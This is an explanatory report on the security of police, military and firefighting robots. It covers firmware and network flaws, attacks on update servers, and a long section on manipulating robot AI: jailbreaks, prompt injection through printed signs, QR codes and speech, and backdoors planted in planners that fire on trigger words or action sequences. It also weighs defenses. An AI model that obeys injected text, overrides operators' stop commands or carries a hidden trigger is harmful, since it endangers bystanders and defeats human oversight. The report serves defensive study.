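Sources disagree on whether a fix exists. INCIBE's two pages both state that "no solution has been reported at this time". The confusion may come from MITRE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), the official catalog entry for the flaw that locks out the operator. It repeats INCIBE's statement but labels the link to INCIBE's page "patch", so anyone who relies on that label, or on software that collects such labels, could conclude that a fix exists. On December 4, 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. still listed the flaws as having no reported solution.

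Ghost Robotics may have given military customers a fix without announcing it. A department that owns a Vision 60 would have to ask the company which versions are safe, because none have been publicly identified.

In the same catalog entry, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation but rated the technical impact as "total". The entry's optional safety rating is blank. The 8.7 score therefore reflects how easily an attacker could get in and how much of the system they could read, change or disable. A flaw in an office server could get the same score, because it doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to get hurt.

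### The Unitree robots

Researchers have studied Unitree's robots more than most. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that it affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. The robots shared encryption keys that were already public, and they did not properly check the setup details they received, so anyone within Bluetooth range could gain full control.

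The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot, but they warned that a compromised robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a security research group, describes a hypothetical hostage incident or bomb disposal job in which an attacker near the scene takes over one robot, walks it toward the others and compromises those as well. Nottinghamshire Police in England had begun testing one of these robots, a Go2, and Makris said the force did not respond to attempts to warn it.

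AHA! estimated the severity at 7.3. The estimate includes no loss of availability, but the demonstration restarted the robot, and a restart is enough to put it out of action in the middle of a job. This omission could matter more than the exact score when a robot is between an officer and a gunman.

It is unclear when the flaw was fixed. Unitree first heard from the researchers in May 2025 and indicated in July that a fix might take years. On September 29, after the disclosure, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! found on October 7 that recent updates had not fixed the flaw. The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, lists Go2 software up to version 1.1.8 as affected. That was the newest Go2 version AHA! had tested, so the record does not show that the next version was safe.

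In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to keep the robots on isolated Wi-Fi networks and turn off Bluetooth, though he told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

#### The Go2 flaws of February 2026

The security researcher Olivier Laflamme and a colleague bought a Go2 and spent a week looking for ways to hack into it. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two methods.

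The first vulnerability affected the robot's middleware, which accepted messages from anyone on the same network. An intruder could leave a program on the robot that would run with full control when the operator pressed a particular button on the handheld controller. The program remained after a restart, according to *CVE-2026-27509* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Checking the operator's identity would not help at that point, because the real operator is the one pressing the button.

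The second flaw was that the robot ran programs owners had created in Unitree's phone app without checking whether anyone had altered them. Someone with access to the owner's phone could change a program, or an attacker could post a harmful one in the app's marketplace for other owners to download and run. NVD's *CVE-2026-27510 Detail* gives this flaw a score of only 6.4, partly because the owner has to do something first, but an attacker using the marketplace does not need to be near the robot.

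Unitree reproduced both flaws. Its security team told Laflamme that version 1.1.13, released in February 2026, dealt with the altered programs, and the company also tightened its review of marketplace uploads. The network attack had already stopped working on the standard version 1.1.11. Laflamme expects it to remain possible on the EDU version because of that product's purpose. Buyers of an EDU robot may therefore have to protect the robot's network themselves.

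In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in the Go2, with a score of 9.4, affecting versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. OffSeq, a company that tracks security threats, knew of no attacks that had used it.

#### The G1 flaws of August 2026

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 humanoid and found two routes to the computer that controls its movement. One starts from the robot's network and needs no login. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates its severity at 8.7 out of 10. The other uses Bluetooth and needs no pairing or password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) rates it at 7.7. Both records cover the G1 EDU with firmware up to version 1.5.2.

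This gives an intruder deeper access than an open command link does, because the intruder can change the software that carries out the commands, including any obstacle avoidance. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme, who listed disabling collision detection and "other safety checks" among the possible results. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

Laflamme's list does not mention the stop command, but an intruder with that much control could probably make the computer ignore a stop message from the controller. This would not disable a switch that cuts power to the motors without involving the computer.

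Laflamme also tested the Bluetooth attack on two G1s in one room and found that it could spread between them. A test with two robots provides little evidence of how the attack would behave in a building with dozens of them.

In July 2026, before the disclosure, a change to Unitree's cloud service blocked the Bluetooth attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it. In late August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any fixed firmware version. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on September 1, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that it blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked it. Laflamme praised the company's response this time, in contrast to the complaints of 2025.

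### Why unauthorized commands work

Middleware such as ROS 2 sorts messages by topic. A planner might publish "walk forward" under one topic, and the program that moves the legs acts on whatever arrives there. With the default settings, any device on the network can publish under the same topic, and messages carry no proof of who sent them. According to INCIBE, the Vision 60 ran ROS 2 this way, without authentication. The first Go2 flaw had a similar cause.

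The arrangement makes sense if only the robot's own parts can reach the network, as might be the case with a few cables sealed inside a metal body. It stops making sense once the network also serves a tablet over Wi-Fi, a 4G modem or a spare socket. A strong Wi-Fi password helps keep intruders out but doesn't limit what they can do once they get in. The robot needs a second check on each command, and ideally a rule about which devices may send which commands, so that a camera program, for example, can't move a leg.

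Shared keys expose a whole fleet at once, as the lawnmowers' shared password did. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reported that every G1, along with other Unitree models, had the same built-in encryption key. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) found a related weakness in the G1's configuration files. Unitree had encrypted them in two layers, an unusually elaborate design, but relied on fixed keys, so someone with a copy of the files could decrypt them elsewhere.

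Boston Dynamics' Spot uses a separate key for each robot, according to Sabouri's survey. An attacker who extracts one Spot's key should gain access to that robot only. The survey compared the makers using public documents, so it describes how Spot should work, not how well it resists an attack.

The G1 flaws also show how a manufacturer can undo the protection of giving each robot its own key. By 2026, an attacker needed key material for the particular G1 they wanted to control. Unitree's cloud service supplied it to anyone with a Unitree account, because it did not check whether that person owned the robot. The July repair added this check. A police or fire department that relies on separate keys also depends on the security of the system that issues them, which may belong to the manufacturer.

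### Exposed robots and ground stations

Some robots have been reachable from anywhere on the internet. DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018), in *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, searched all of the internet's main address system for computers running ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2. They found a number of robots whose sensors and motors were open to anyone. With permission from a research group at a US university, they moved the group's robot and viewed images from its camera.

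ROS 2 introduced a new messaging layer, which usually uses a standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service). In one month of scanning, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found more than 600 DDS services open to the internet in 34 countries. Not all of these were robots, because other kinds of machinery use DDS too. The researchers also reported 13 flaws in the six most common versions of DDS, including one in the standard itself, which Mayoral-Vilches says were disclosed in November 2021. Both scans are now several years old. They show that owners sometimes connect such systems directly to the internet, but not how many robots are exposed today.

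Ground stations are a more current concern for drone operators. UgCS is software for planning and controlling drone flights, and its server can run on a network shared by several operators. In November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59104* (2026) reported that an attacker could bypass the login on some UgCS servers over a network, without a password. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Version 6.2 fixes it, and OffSeq found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

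The record rates the harm to the server and lists none to other systems, so for a ground station it leaves out any harm to the drones. An intruder at the server might be able to change a flight plan or send an order that the drone treats as genuine, depending on what the server controls and whether the drone makes its own checks. Encrypting the radio link would not prevent this, because the false order would enter before encryption.

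### How close an intruder has to be

On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of published flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that 897 of the 1,134 records it assessed described flaws that an attacker could use over a network or from nearby. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 described attacks over a network that needed no login and no action by the user. These counts don't show how many robots an attacker could reach.

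Most of the attacks on the Vision 60, Go2 and G1 require the intruder to be within radio range or already on the local network. That requirement protects a robot well in a locked fire station, but much less during a siege, when police deliberately send the robot toward the suspect, or on a battlefield where the enemy is listening for radio signals. The attacks also require skill, though less once a method has been published. Laflamme needed months to find the G1 flaws, and someone who copies a published method may need far less time.

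A few routes work from much farther away, including the Vision 60's 4G connection, the Go2's program marketplace and Unitree's remote access service. On the older Go1, that service showed live video without a login, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers working on robots they owned or had permission to use. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a survey of 89 studies that reports no known major public cyberattack on a humanoid robot. He told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are cheap and easy to buy. Unitree's long list of flaws therefore does not prove that its robots are less secure than the far more expensive Spot.

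The Vision 60 findings matter most for military users, but they also leave the largest gap, because INCIBE does not state how many robots the researchers tested or whether any had a military radio. An army might replace Wi-Fi with its own encrypted radio, which could block access from outside. The radio would not add authentication inside the robot, so someone who captured a tablet or plugged a device into the robot's body might still get in.

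## Can a robot's AI be turned against its operator without breaking in?

A robot's AI can be turned against its operator without a break-in if a language model or vision-language model helps choose what the robot does. Researchers have changed the decisions of such systems with printed signs, a QR code and nearby speech, without touching the robot's network, passwords or software. In one test, a printed sign changed a model's answer from "stop" to "go" in about nine out of ten photographs from a small vehicle's camera. Many police, military and fire robots still move only when a person works the controls, so such a sign cannot redirect them.

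### From a sentence to a movement

A language model takes in text and generates more text. A vision-language model takes in images as well. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use such models. They describe the path from an instruction to a movement roughly as follows:

1. Perception software turns camera images and other sensor data into a description of the surroundings.
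2. The planner combines that description with the operator's instruction and produces a list of steps, such as "go to the door, look inside, report".
3. Another program turns the next step into an action that the robot can perform.
4. The motion software and the motors carry out the action.

A language or vision-language model usually does the planning. A vision-language-action model both plans and chooses the action, so there may be no written plan to check before the robot acts.

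The weakness lies in how the model combines its inputs. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the calculation as

*y* = *f*ₗ(*f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*)).

Here *I* is the camera image and *p* is the text that the developer and operator give the model. The functions *f*ᵥ and *f*ₜ convert both into numbers of the same kind, and the language model *f*ₗ uses them together to produce the answer *y*. The words on a sign enter through *I* and the operator's order enters through *p*, but both end up in the same calculation, which doesn't verify who wrote which words or who has the right to give orders. Developers can train a model to favor the operator's text, but the resulting tendency is a much weaker protection than a password check.

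Authentication would have protected the Vision 60's command link, but it does not solve this problem, because the operator's order is genuine and the robot sees the sign separately through its camera. The camera is also working correctly, and the sign is real, unlike the false satellite, camera and lidar signals covered in "Does autonomy protect a robot from jamming and false signals?" A developer cannot simply have the robot ignore all writing, because a search robot should heed a gas warning on a door.

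### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is wording that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In 2024, a team that included University of Pennsylvania researchers developed RoboPAIR, an algorithm for jailbreaking any robot controlled by a language model. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes experiments with three robotic systems, including the Unitree Go2 and a wheeled robot that used ChatGPT. Gong and colleagues identify the wheeled robot as a Clearpath Jackal and report that the team got both robots to carry out harmful behaviors.

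Someone can jailbreak a robot only if they can give it instructions. In a police force, that person might be an officer misusing the robot or someone who has picked up an unlocked control unit. The model's refusals are then one of the last barriers to misuse, and RoboPAIR showed that they are weak.

Some robots may accept instructions from anyone within earshot. The Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower, is built on the Go2. According to the University of Pennsylvania article, a YouTuber used a voice command to get it to shoot flames at him.

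Speech can also be the first step of an ordinary break-in. The Chaos Computer Club's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the summary of a conference talk, describes how the speakers jailbroke the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid with one spoken or typed sentence, then gained full control of the robot's computer. An intruder with that control can do everything described for the G1 in the previous section, including making changes that remain after the conversation ends. The AI agent would be much less useful as a way in if it didn't have permission to run other programs on the robot.

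### Printed signs

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text, audio or images that a model processes. The attacker does not need to be a user of the robot. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) presents the CHAI project as the first academic study of such attacks through text in a robot's surroundings.

Burbano and colleagues assumed the attacker could put up a sign but could not touch the robot or alter its camera feed. Their attacker also knew the robot's task and the developer's standing instructions to the model, and could test signs on the same model beforehand. A group preparing an ambush might manage all of that, but a suspect surprised by police at home probably could not.

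The researchers tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and InternVL2.5 8B, a small model that anyone can download. They set three tasks using images: choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, finding a police car from the air, and deciding what a self-driving car should do. They then printed signs and tested them on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its way. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The results for the three image tasks come from images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

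| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Make a driving decision | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

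The "no sign" columns show how often a model gives the attacker's answer by mistake. Without a sign, InternVL did so in a third of the driving images, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer of these mistakes but followed the signs more often, which the researchers attribute to its better reading of text. Newer models that read even better will therefore not necessarily be safer.

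The real-vehicle figures count the model's answers to photographs from the vehicle's camera, so they do not measure how often it would have crashed. A separate simulation followed a drone through a whole landing. Without a sign, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92 percent of runs when a sign was placed there.

GPT-4o's written explanations show where the decision went wrong. In one case, the model identified that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but ordered it to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe. Better obstacle detection would not have changed that answer, but a separate brake that responds to obstacles regardless of the model's plan might have prevented a collision.

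Making a sign that works takes some preparation. In the landing task, GPT-4o followed signs with well-chosen words but ordinary colors only 25.5 percent of the time. Adjusting the signs' appearance raised that to 72.8 percent on the images used to design them. Plain lettering was more effective in the police car task, in which a hypothetical police drone searched for a missing patrol car. Well-chosen words on a civilian car led the model to identify it as the police vehicle 86.5 percent of the time, so the drone would have followed the wrong car.

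### The Black Hat demonstration

In August 2026, a group called BT6 demonstrated prompt injection on a physical Go2 at Black Hat USA, a security conference. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that BT6 tested the robot with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, two Google models made for robots. The attacks went through the robot's standard camera and microphone, so BT6 did not need to hack the controller, steal a password or change the firmware.

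In one experiment, BT6 compared the robot's behavior before, during and after phrases were spoken near it. The model took in the phrases as input, and the robot could then behave more aggressively. In another experiment, BT6 showed the camera a QR code containing an instruction to run up to a person and jump, and the robot's behavior changed noticeably. People cannot read a QR code by eye, so an officer standing beside the robot would not know what the code contained.

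Antipov gives no number of trials or success rate, so the demonstration shows that these attacks can affect a real robot's behavior, but not how reliably. CHAI reports measured success rates but no count of physical collisions.

BT6 also described how an injected instruction can make a robot ignore later orders, delay them or interpret them differently. If an operator's spoken "stop" passes through the same language model, an attacker's earlier message could interfere with it. A stop button that acts directly on the motor controllers avoids that problem.

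The group found a function in the Go2's firmware with a name that refers to attacking people, though the name does not prove what the function does. The group also found a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. A model can call only the functions that developers connect to it, so developers can reduce the danger by leaving out any that the mission does not need.

### Hidden triggers

A sign or spoken phrase works on an unaltered model, but a backdoor has to be planted beforehand, usually by someone who supplies or trains part of the AI. That person does not have to break into the robot, because the owner installs the altered part.

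Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University in New York State studied this question in *MuTRAP*. They assumed a common arrangement in which many robots share a general language model on a server, and a developer adds a small set of learned values to adapt it to one kind of robot. The attacker in their study either supplies the training data for those values or has access to the training itself, but cannot change the robot's hardware or the shared model.

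The team trained seven models on 5,000 examples of household tasks and in most experiments altered about a tenth of the data. They gave each model two trigger words that are meaningless to an ordinary user. The models produced the harmful steps 97.3 to 100 percent of the time when the instruction contained a trigger, and safe plans at least 99.4 percent of the time when it didn't. The models were small or old, including GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.1 8B, so the figures may not apply to the largest current ones.

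In a household simulator, five models' average success rates on ordinary tasks rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points after the backdoor attack, so an owner who checked only the average would see nothing wrong. Results on individual tasks changed much more. GPT-2 Large's success at petting a cat fell from 76.9 to 49.2 percent, while its success at reading a book doubled to 66.7 percent. The averages were also low, between 37 and 71 percent, so these planners would be a poor choice for a rescue mission even without an attacker.

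Testing might still reveal some backdoors. In a version with 20 triggers, ordinary words set off the harmful behavior by accident 1.6 percent of the time. If each try were independent, a tester who added 100 different odd words to an instruction would have about an 80 percent chance of setting it off at least once:

1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80.

The tester would have to think of trying this, and put the words in the right part of the instruction.

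The team also ran the altered planner on a real robot arm mounted on a mobile base. When they asked it to serve an apple and included a trigger, it cut a toy hand with a toy knife. They did not measure a success rate for this demonstration. A CTV News report on the work, Van Wonderen's *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (2026), quotes a press release in which team member Adnan Siraj Rakin said that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party. A buyer who trusts a robot's maker therefore also has to ask who trained its model and where the data came from.

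The Binghamton attacker still has to get a trigger word into the robot's instructions. *Silent Sabotage* (Yang, 2026) describes a backdoor that is instead triggered by a rare sequence of the robot's own past actions. It could make the robot stop completely or collide with something, and it worked almost every time in simulations with several robots and language models. A fire robot with such a backdoor could pass every routine exercise and then perform the triggering sequence for the first time during a real rescue.

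### A sign in a damaged building

Suppose a fire crew sends a search robot into a partly collapsed apartment building. The operator tells it to check every room on the second floor and report any people. A vision-language model reads the camera images and plans the route.

One door has a notice that a crew has already searched the room, but someone is lying unconscious inside. The model removes the room from its plan because of the notice, and the robot's final report lists the floor as finished.

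An attacker could have put the notice there, but it could just as well be left over from a training exercise, or a previous crew could have marked the wrong door. The method of working back from the harm, described in "Four views of what security owes to safety", treats these causes together because in each case the hazard is that the robot can cancel part of a search based on unverified writing.

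As noted under the containment view, a monitor that checks only motion would not prevent this, because the robot moves safely throughout.

A better design would keep the list of rooms in an ordinary program outside the model. The model could recommend skipping a room, but only the operator could remove it from the list. The robot would send a photograph of the notice and mark the room as unsearched until someone decided. This would take the operator a few seconds per notice and protect against both deliberate attacks and honest mistakes. The robot could still respond to a gas warning by stopping to ask, without declaring the room empty.

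### How well do the defenses work?

RoboGuard, which several of RoboPAIR's developers helped to create, checks a language model's plan before the robot carries it out. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. RoboGuard first applies general safety rules to the robot's surroundings, so a rule against blocking exits, for example, would become a rule about a particular door. RoboGuard then removes unsafe plans.

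Altaweel and colleagues, who were proposing an alternative, object that defenses based on formal rules need careful definitions and expert knowledge, and usually transfer poorly to new settings. The objection applies to the damaged building, where a rule against skipping a room without the operator's approval would prevent the error only if someone had thought to write it.

An alternative, PROTEA, uses a second language model as a judge. The judge ignores objects irrelevant to the plan, then checks each step and tracks what has changed. This helps when no single step looks harmful, as when a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup and later serves coffee in it.

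To test PROTEA, the researchers took 750 household plans from a simulator and wrote 91 harmful behaviors to insert into them. They compared PROTEA with a simple check where the judge reads the whole plan once. The table gives results for three of the six judges. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Judge | Simple check, recall | Simple check, precision | PROTEA, recall | PROTEA, precision |
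|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these judges, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as the simple check but raised more false alarms. Judging one step at a time made harmless actions, such as walking toward a trash can, look suspicious. PROTEA did help three weaker judges, including Microsoft's Phi-4, which had missed about half of the harmful plans in the simple check.

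False alarms would be a bigger problem in service than in the test, because real attacks are rare. If half of the test plans were harmful, an assumption made here for illustration, Grok-3-mini wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the safe ones in the simple check. At that rate, if a fire department ran 1,000 plans and an attacker had altered one, Grok-3-mini would probably catch it but would also raise about 73 false alarms, so crews might soon start to dismiss its warnings.

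An attacker can also exploit a robot's caution. A robot that stops whenever it is warned of danger will also stop for a false warning, and stopping it may be all a gunman wants. Training a model to be more careful therefore reduces some risks and increases others.

These judges looked for harmful actions that someone had added to a plan. The abandoned room is a harder case because the harm comes from a missing step. All six judges had the most trouble with plans that lost important items, such as keys or a phone. In those plans, the action looks ordinary and the harm depends on what the object means to its owner. PROTEA also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and has an accurate description of the surroundings. If that description presents the false notice as fact, the judge may accept the decision to skip the room.

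Filtering the operator's words protects even less. Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction without harmful language can still lead to a dangerous action, and that text filters do not check whether a movement is physically safe. They want the robot's software to check both the meaning of each proposed action and whether it stays within the limits of the machine and its surroundings.

Gong and colleagues found mismatches between the threats and the available defenses, and gaps in how researchers evaluate them. They trace risks that begin in one part of a system and cause harm in another. For example, an altered model can lead to unsafe movement, and a compromised cloud service can change the information that a sound model uses to make decisions. A filter at the operator's end protects against neither. They also note that earlier reviews paid less attention to privacy than to attacks,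 although a police robot's camera and microphone record people's homes.

### How many robots in service are exposed?

The usual objection is that few police, military or fire robots take free-form spoken or written orders, and it is a strong one for the machines in use today. Shark Robotics described its firefighting robots as remotely operated, and police operators make the decisions when Spot enters a standoff. If an officer steers with a joystick and the robot has no language model, a misleading sign can at most mislead the officer. For those robots, the unprotected command links described in the previous section are a more immediate danger.

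However, the gap between research robots and service robots is narrow. Al Nahian and colleagues cite Spot's developer software as an example of a robot connecting to a general language model on someone else's server. Unitree's humanoids already carry an AI agent that responds to speech. BT6 noted that police and military organizations were using or testing robots like the Go2, and Nottinghamshire Police had begun testing the Go2 itself. A police force can own a Go2 without connecting a language model to it, so having one does not show that officers give it spoken orders.

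A robot that a department already owns may also gain this weakness through an update. Sheh and colleagues warned that updates can add AI components that even the vendor's representative does not know about. A buyer could ask whether any model interprets speech, writing or images, which of the robot's functions it can call, and whether the operator can switch the model off while keeping manual control.

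AI can cause harm even when it doesn't control a robot's movement. South Korea's fire research institute plans to have AI analyze what robots and drones find and pass the results to the commander. If a vision-language model writes that analysis, a notice on a door could cause the commander's summary to wrongly list an unsearched room as searched, even though a person steered the robot. Showing the original video beside the summary could help the commander notice the error, but only if there is time to watch it.

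## Do software updates make a fielded robot safer or more exposed?

Updates make a robot safer if it checks who issued them and its owner decides when to install them. Without those safeguards, updates can be used to alter or disable a whole fleet at once. In autumn 2026, an attack on a German drone maker's update server led the German armed forces to ground all their drones from that company, although nobody has shown that the attack changed any of the drones.

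### When attackers reach the update server

Quantum Systems supplies Vector reconnaissance drones to Ukraine and to the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. Operators use its QBase program to plan and monitor flights and to process what the drones record. In late October 2026, the company detected an intrusion. Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026), citing the German magazine Der Spiegel, reports that the intruders had put malicious code on the update server, disguised as a QBase update. The code spread to servers at the Bundeswehr and other customers before an inspection found it. The Bundeswehr then stopped using all the company's drones, as Euronews' *Bundeswehr besorgt nach Cyberangriff auf deutsche Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026) also reported.

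According to Militarnyi, the malicious update did not reach the drones, but Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю*, says only that nobody has confirmed an infection on board. It is also unknown how many customers installed the file, or whether the intruders gained lasting access to customers' networks. As with the UgCS flaw, an altered ground station could be dangerous even if every drone were untouched.

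Quantum Systems says that it contained the attack and that operators face no risk. The Bundeswehr was the only customer to ground the drones as a precaution, and they were flying again by November 13. The grounding reportedly kept the company out of recent military exercises. The known harm therefore came from the grounding, which might have been shorter if the Bundeswehr could have quickly proved which software each drone and ground station was running.

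A similar attack hit the Russian side in 2025. A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front makes "1001", modified firmware that removes flight limits from Chinese DJI drones and makes them harder to mislead with false satellite signals. Service centers install it from laptops that receive new versions from the group's servers. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that intruders entered those servers, showed false messages on the laptops and shut the system down. The group told the centers to disconnect their laptops.

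The attack probably happened, because the group had little to gain from announcing such an embarrassing failure. Its extent is much less certain. The Record and the researcher it quotes, Oleg Shakirov, both relied on the group's own statement, so their accounts do not confirm each other. In *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, Shakirov says the group found no changes in the firmware it had installed during the week before the attack. Nobody outside the group has checked this, and nobody has claimed responsibility for the attack.

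Shakirov estimates that a pause would have held back 500 to 560 drones a day, based on the group's claim to have modified 250,000 drones by the end of May 2025, which outsiders cannot verify. A slow channel also limits how quickly a malicious version spreads. If the figures are right, one that went unnoticed for a week would have reached about 3,900 drones, or 1.6 percent of the total, while an automatic update over the internet could have reached most of the connected ones overnight. A maker can get some of the same protection by sending each update to a few robots first and waiting before updating the rest.

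### How a signed update works

A signed update depends on two mathematically linked keys. The maker signs the update with a private key, which it keeps secret. Every robot carries the public key, which can only check signatures, so an intruder who copies it from a robot cannot use it to sign a fake update.

1. **Signing.** The maker runs the finished update through a hash function, a calculation that produces a short fingerprint of the file. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint. The maker uses the private key to produce a signature for that fingerprint and sends it with the update.
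2. **Signature check.** The robot calculates the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the public key to check the signature. It rejects a file that someone altered on the way or planted on the update server. The check fails to protect the robot if an intruder has the private key, or changed the program before the maker signed it.
3. **Version check.** Old updates have genuine signatures too, so an attacker could send one that contains a known flaw. The robot therefore refuses any version below a minimum number, which it keeps in protected memory.
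4. **Secure start-up.** Each time the robot starts, a small program in permanent memory checks the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on. This catches changes that an intruder made directly to the robot's software without using an update. An intruder who breaks in while the robot is running can still do harm until it restarts.
5. **Return to the old version.** The robot installs the update in a spare storage area and keeps the old software. If the new version does not start or fails a self-test, the robot goes back. A power cut or a faulty update then does not leave a crew with a dead machine.

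The version check can conflict with the ability to return to old software. If the robot raises its minimum version as soon as it installs an update, it cannot go back when the update fails. If it never raises the minimum, an attacker may be able to force it back to a version with a known flaw. A common solution is to raise the minimum only after the new version has passed its tests. For a four-legged robot, these tests should include standing, walking and stopping in a clear space as well as starting up, all before it discards the old version, because software that loads correctly could still make the robot misplace a foot.

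Quantum Systems has not published details of how QBase verified its updates. If the intruders controlled only the update server and the company kept its private key on a separate machine, a signature check on the customers' computers should have rejected the file.

### Robots that accept unsigned firmware

Some robots on sale lack these protections. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details behind the 38 flaws that IOActive and Alias Robotics reported in a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner. The exoskeleton's updates had no signature, only a 16-bit checksum, a number calculated from the file to detect errors. A randomly damaged file has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing this check, which is reasonable protection against a bad connection. But the checksum doesn't stop an attacker, who can calculate the correct one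 for an altered file just as the maker does.

The window cleaner accepted firmware data over Bluetooth without checking for a signature, and its maker sent updates over an unencrypted connection. IOActive concluded that replacing the firmware on either robot would be trivially easy, but its tests confirmed only that the window cleaner accepted harmless test data. The team did not report installing and running altered firmware on either machine. IOActive had already found unsigned updates in its 2017 study of robots from other makers, so the problem is at least nine years old.

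### The maker's own way in

A remote access service can let someone change a robot's software without sending an update. The undocumented service on Unitree's Go1 robot dog, described under the supplier view, used a product called CloudSail. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) explains that the service gave anyone with the key complete control of the robot and a way into the owner's network.

Someone first reported the suspected backdoor to Unitree on Twitter in December 2023. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the details on March 21, 2025, and Unitree canceled the key two days later without announcing it. AHA! still advised owners to disable the service, because a new key would open it again. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) lists no fix from the maker, which is consistent with the canceled key because Unitree made that change on the server side and left the service on the robots.

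The House committee's letter described earlier cited 1,900 connected robots. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* gives the exact figure as 1,919, but that includes every device that had ever connected, and only two were active when the researchers looked. The total is a fair measure of how far the service had spread, but not of how many robots an intruder could have controlled that week.

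Unitree told Axios that hackers had illegally obtained the management key. The company said it had shut the service down completely, that its newer models were unaffected, and that such services were common on robots. Makris could not tell whether Unitree had meant to spy on customers or had just been careless. The researchers argued that, either way, the owner should decide whether to turn on remote access.

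The dispute continued with newer models. According to Pandaily, Unitree says its robots are offline by default and, once an owner connects them, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status. But Mayoral-Vilches had found that the G1 humanoid kept lasting connections to outside servers, which carried audio, images and data about the robot's surroundings without the owner's explicit consent. Independent tests of the current firmware could settle which description is right today.

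Owners who block the maker's servers may lose functions they want. Unitree advertises the G1's cloud connection for both remote operation and continuous updates, so cutting it off could end both. Makris and Finisterre went further and advised Go1 owners to take the robot off their networks permanently. That matters little if an officer always controls the robot from the next room, but a department that sends live video to a distant command post through the maker's servers would lose a function it bought the robot for.

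A better design would separate these functions so that an owner could allow updates but refuse incoming commands. The robot could also accept an update from a file that the department had downloaded and tested. A signature check works the same way however the file arrives, so a robot does not need a permanent connection to its maker to stay up to date.

### Why robots go without updates

Many robots stay unpatched because they are rarely connected. A ground robot near the front may have only a narrow radio link, and a police robot may spend months in a van. Isolating a robot, as Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to do, protects it from distant attackers, but someone then has to bring each update to it by hand.

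Missions also delay updates. A crew cannot restart a robot while it is carrying a hose or watching a gunman, and a busy fleet may have no quiet week for replacing its software. Commanders have good reason to insist that no robot install anything until they release it from duty, but if nobody sets a date for the update, it may never be installed.

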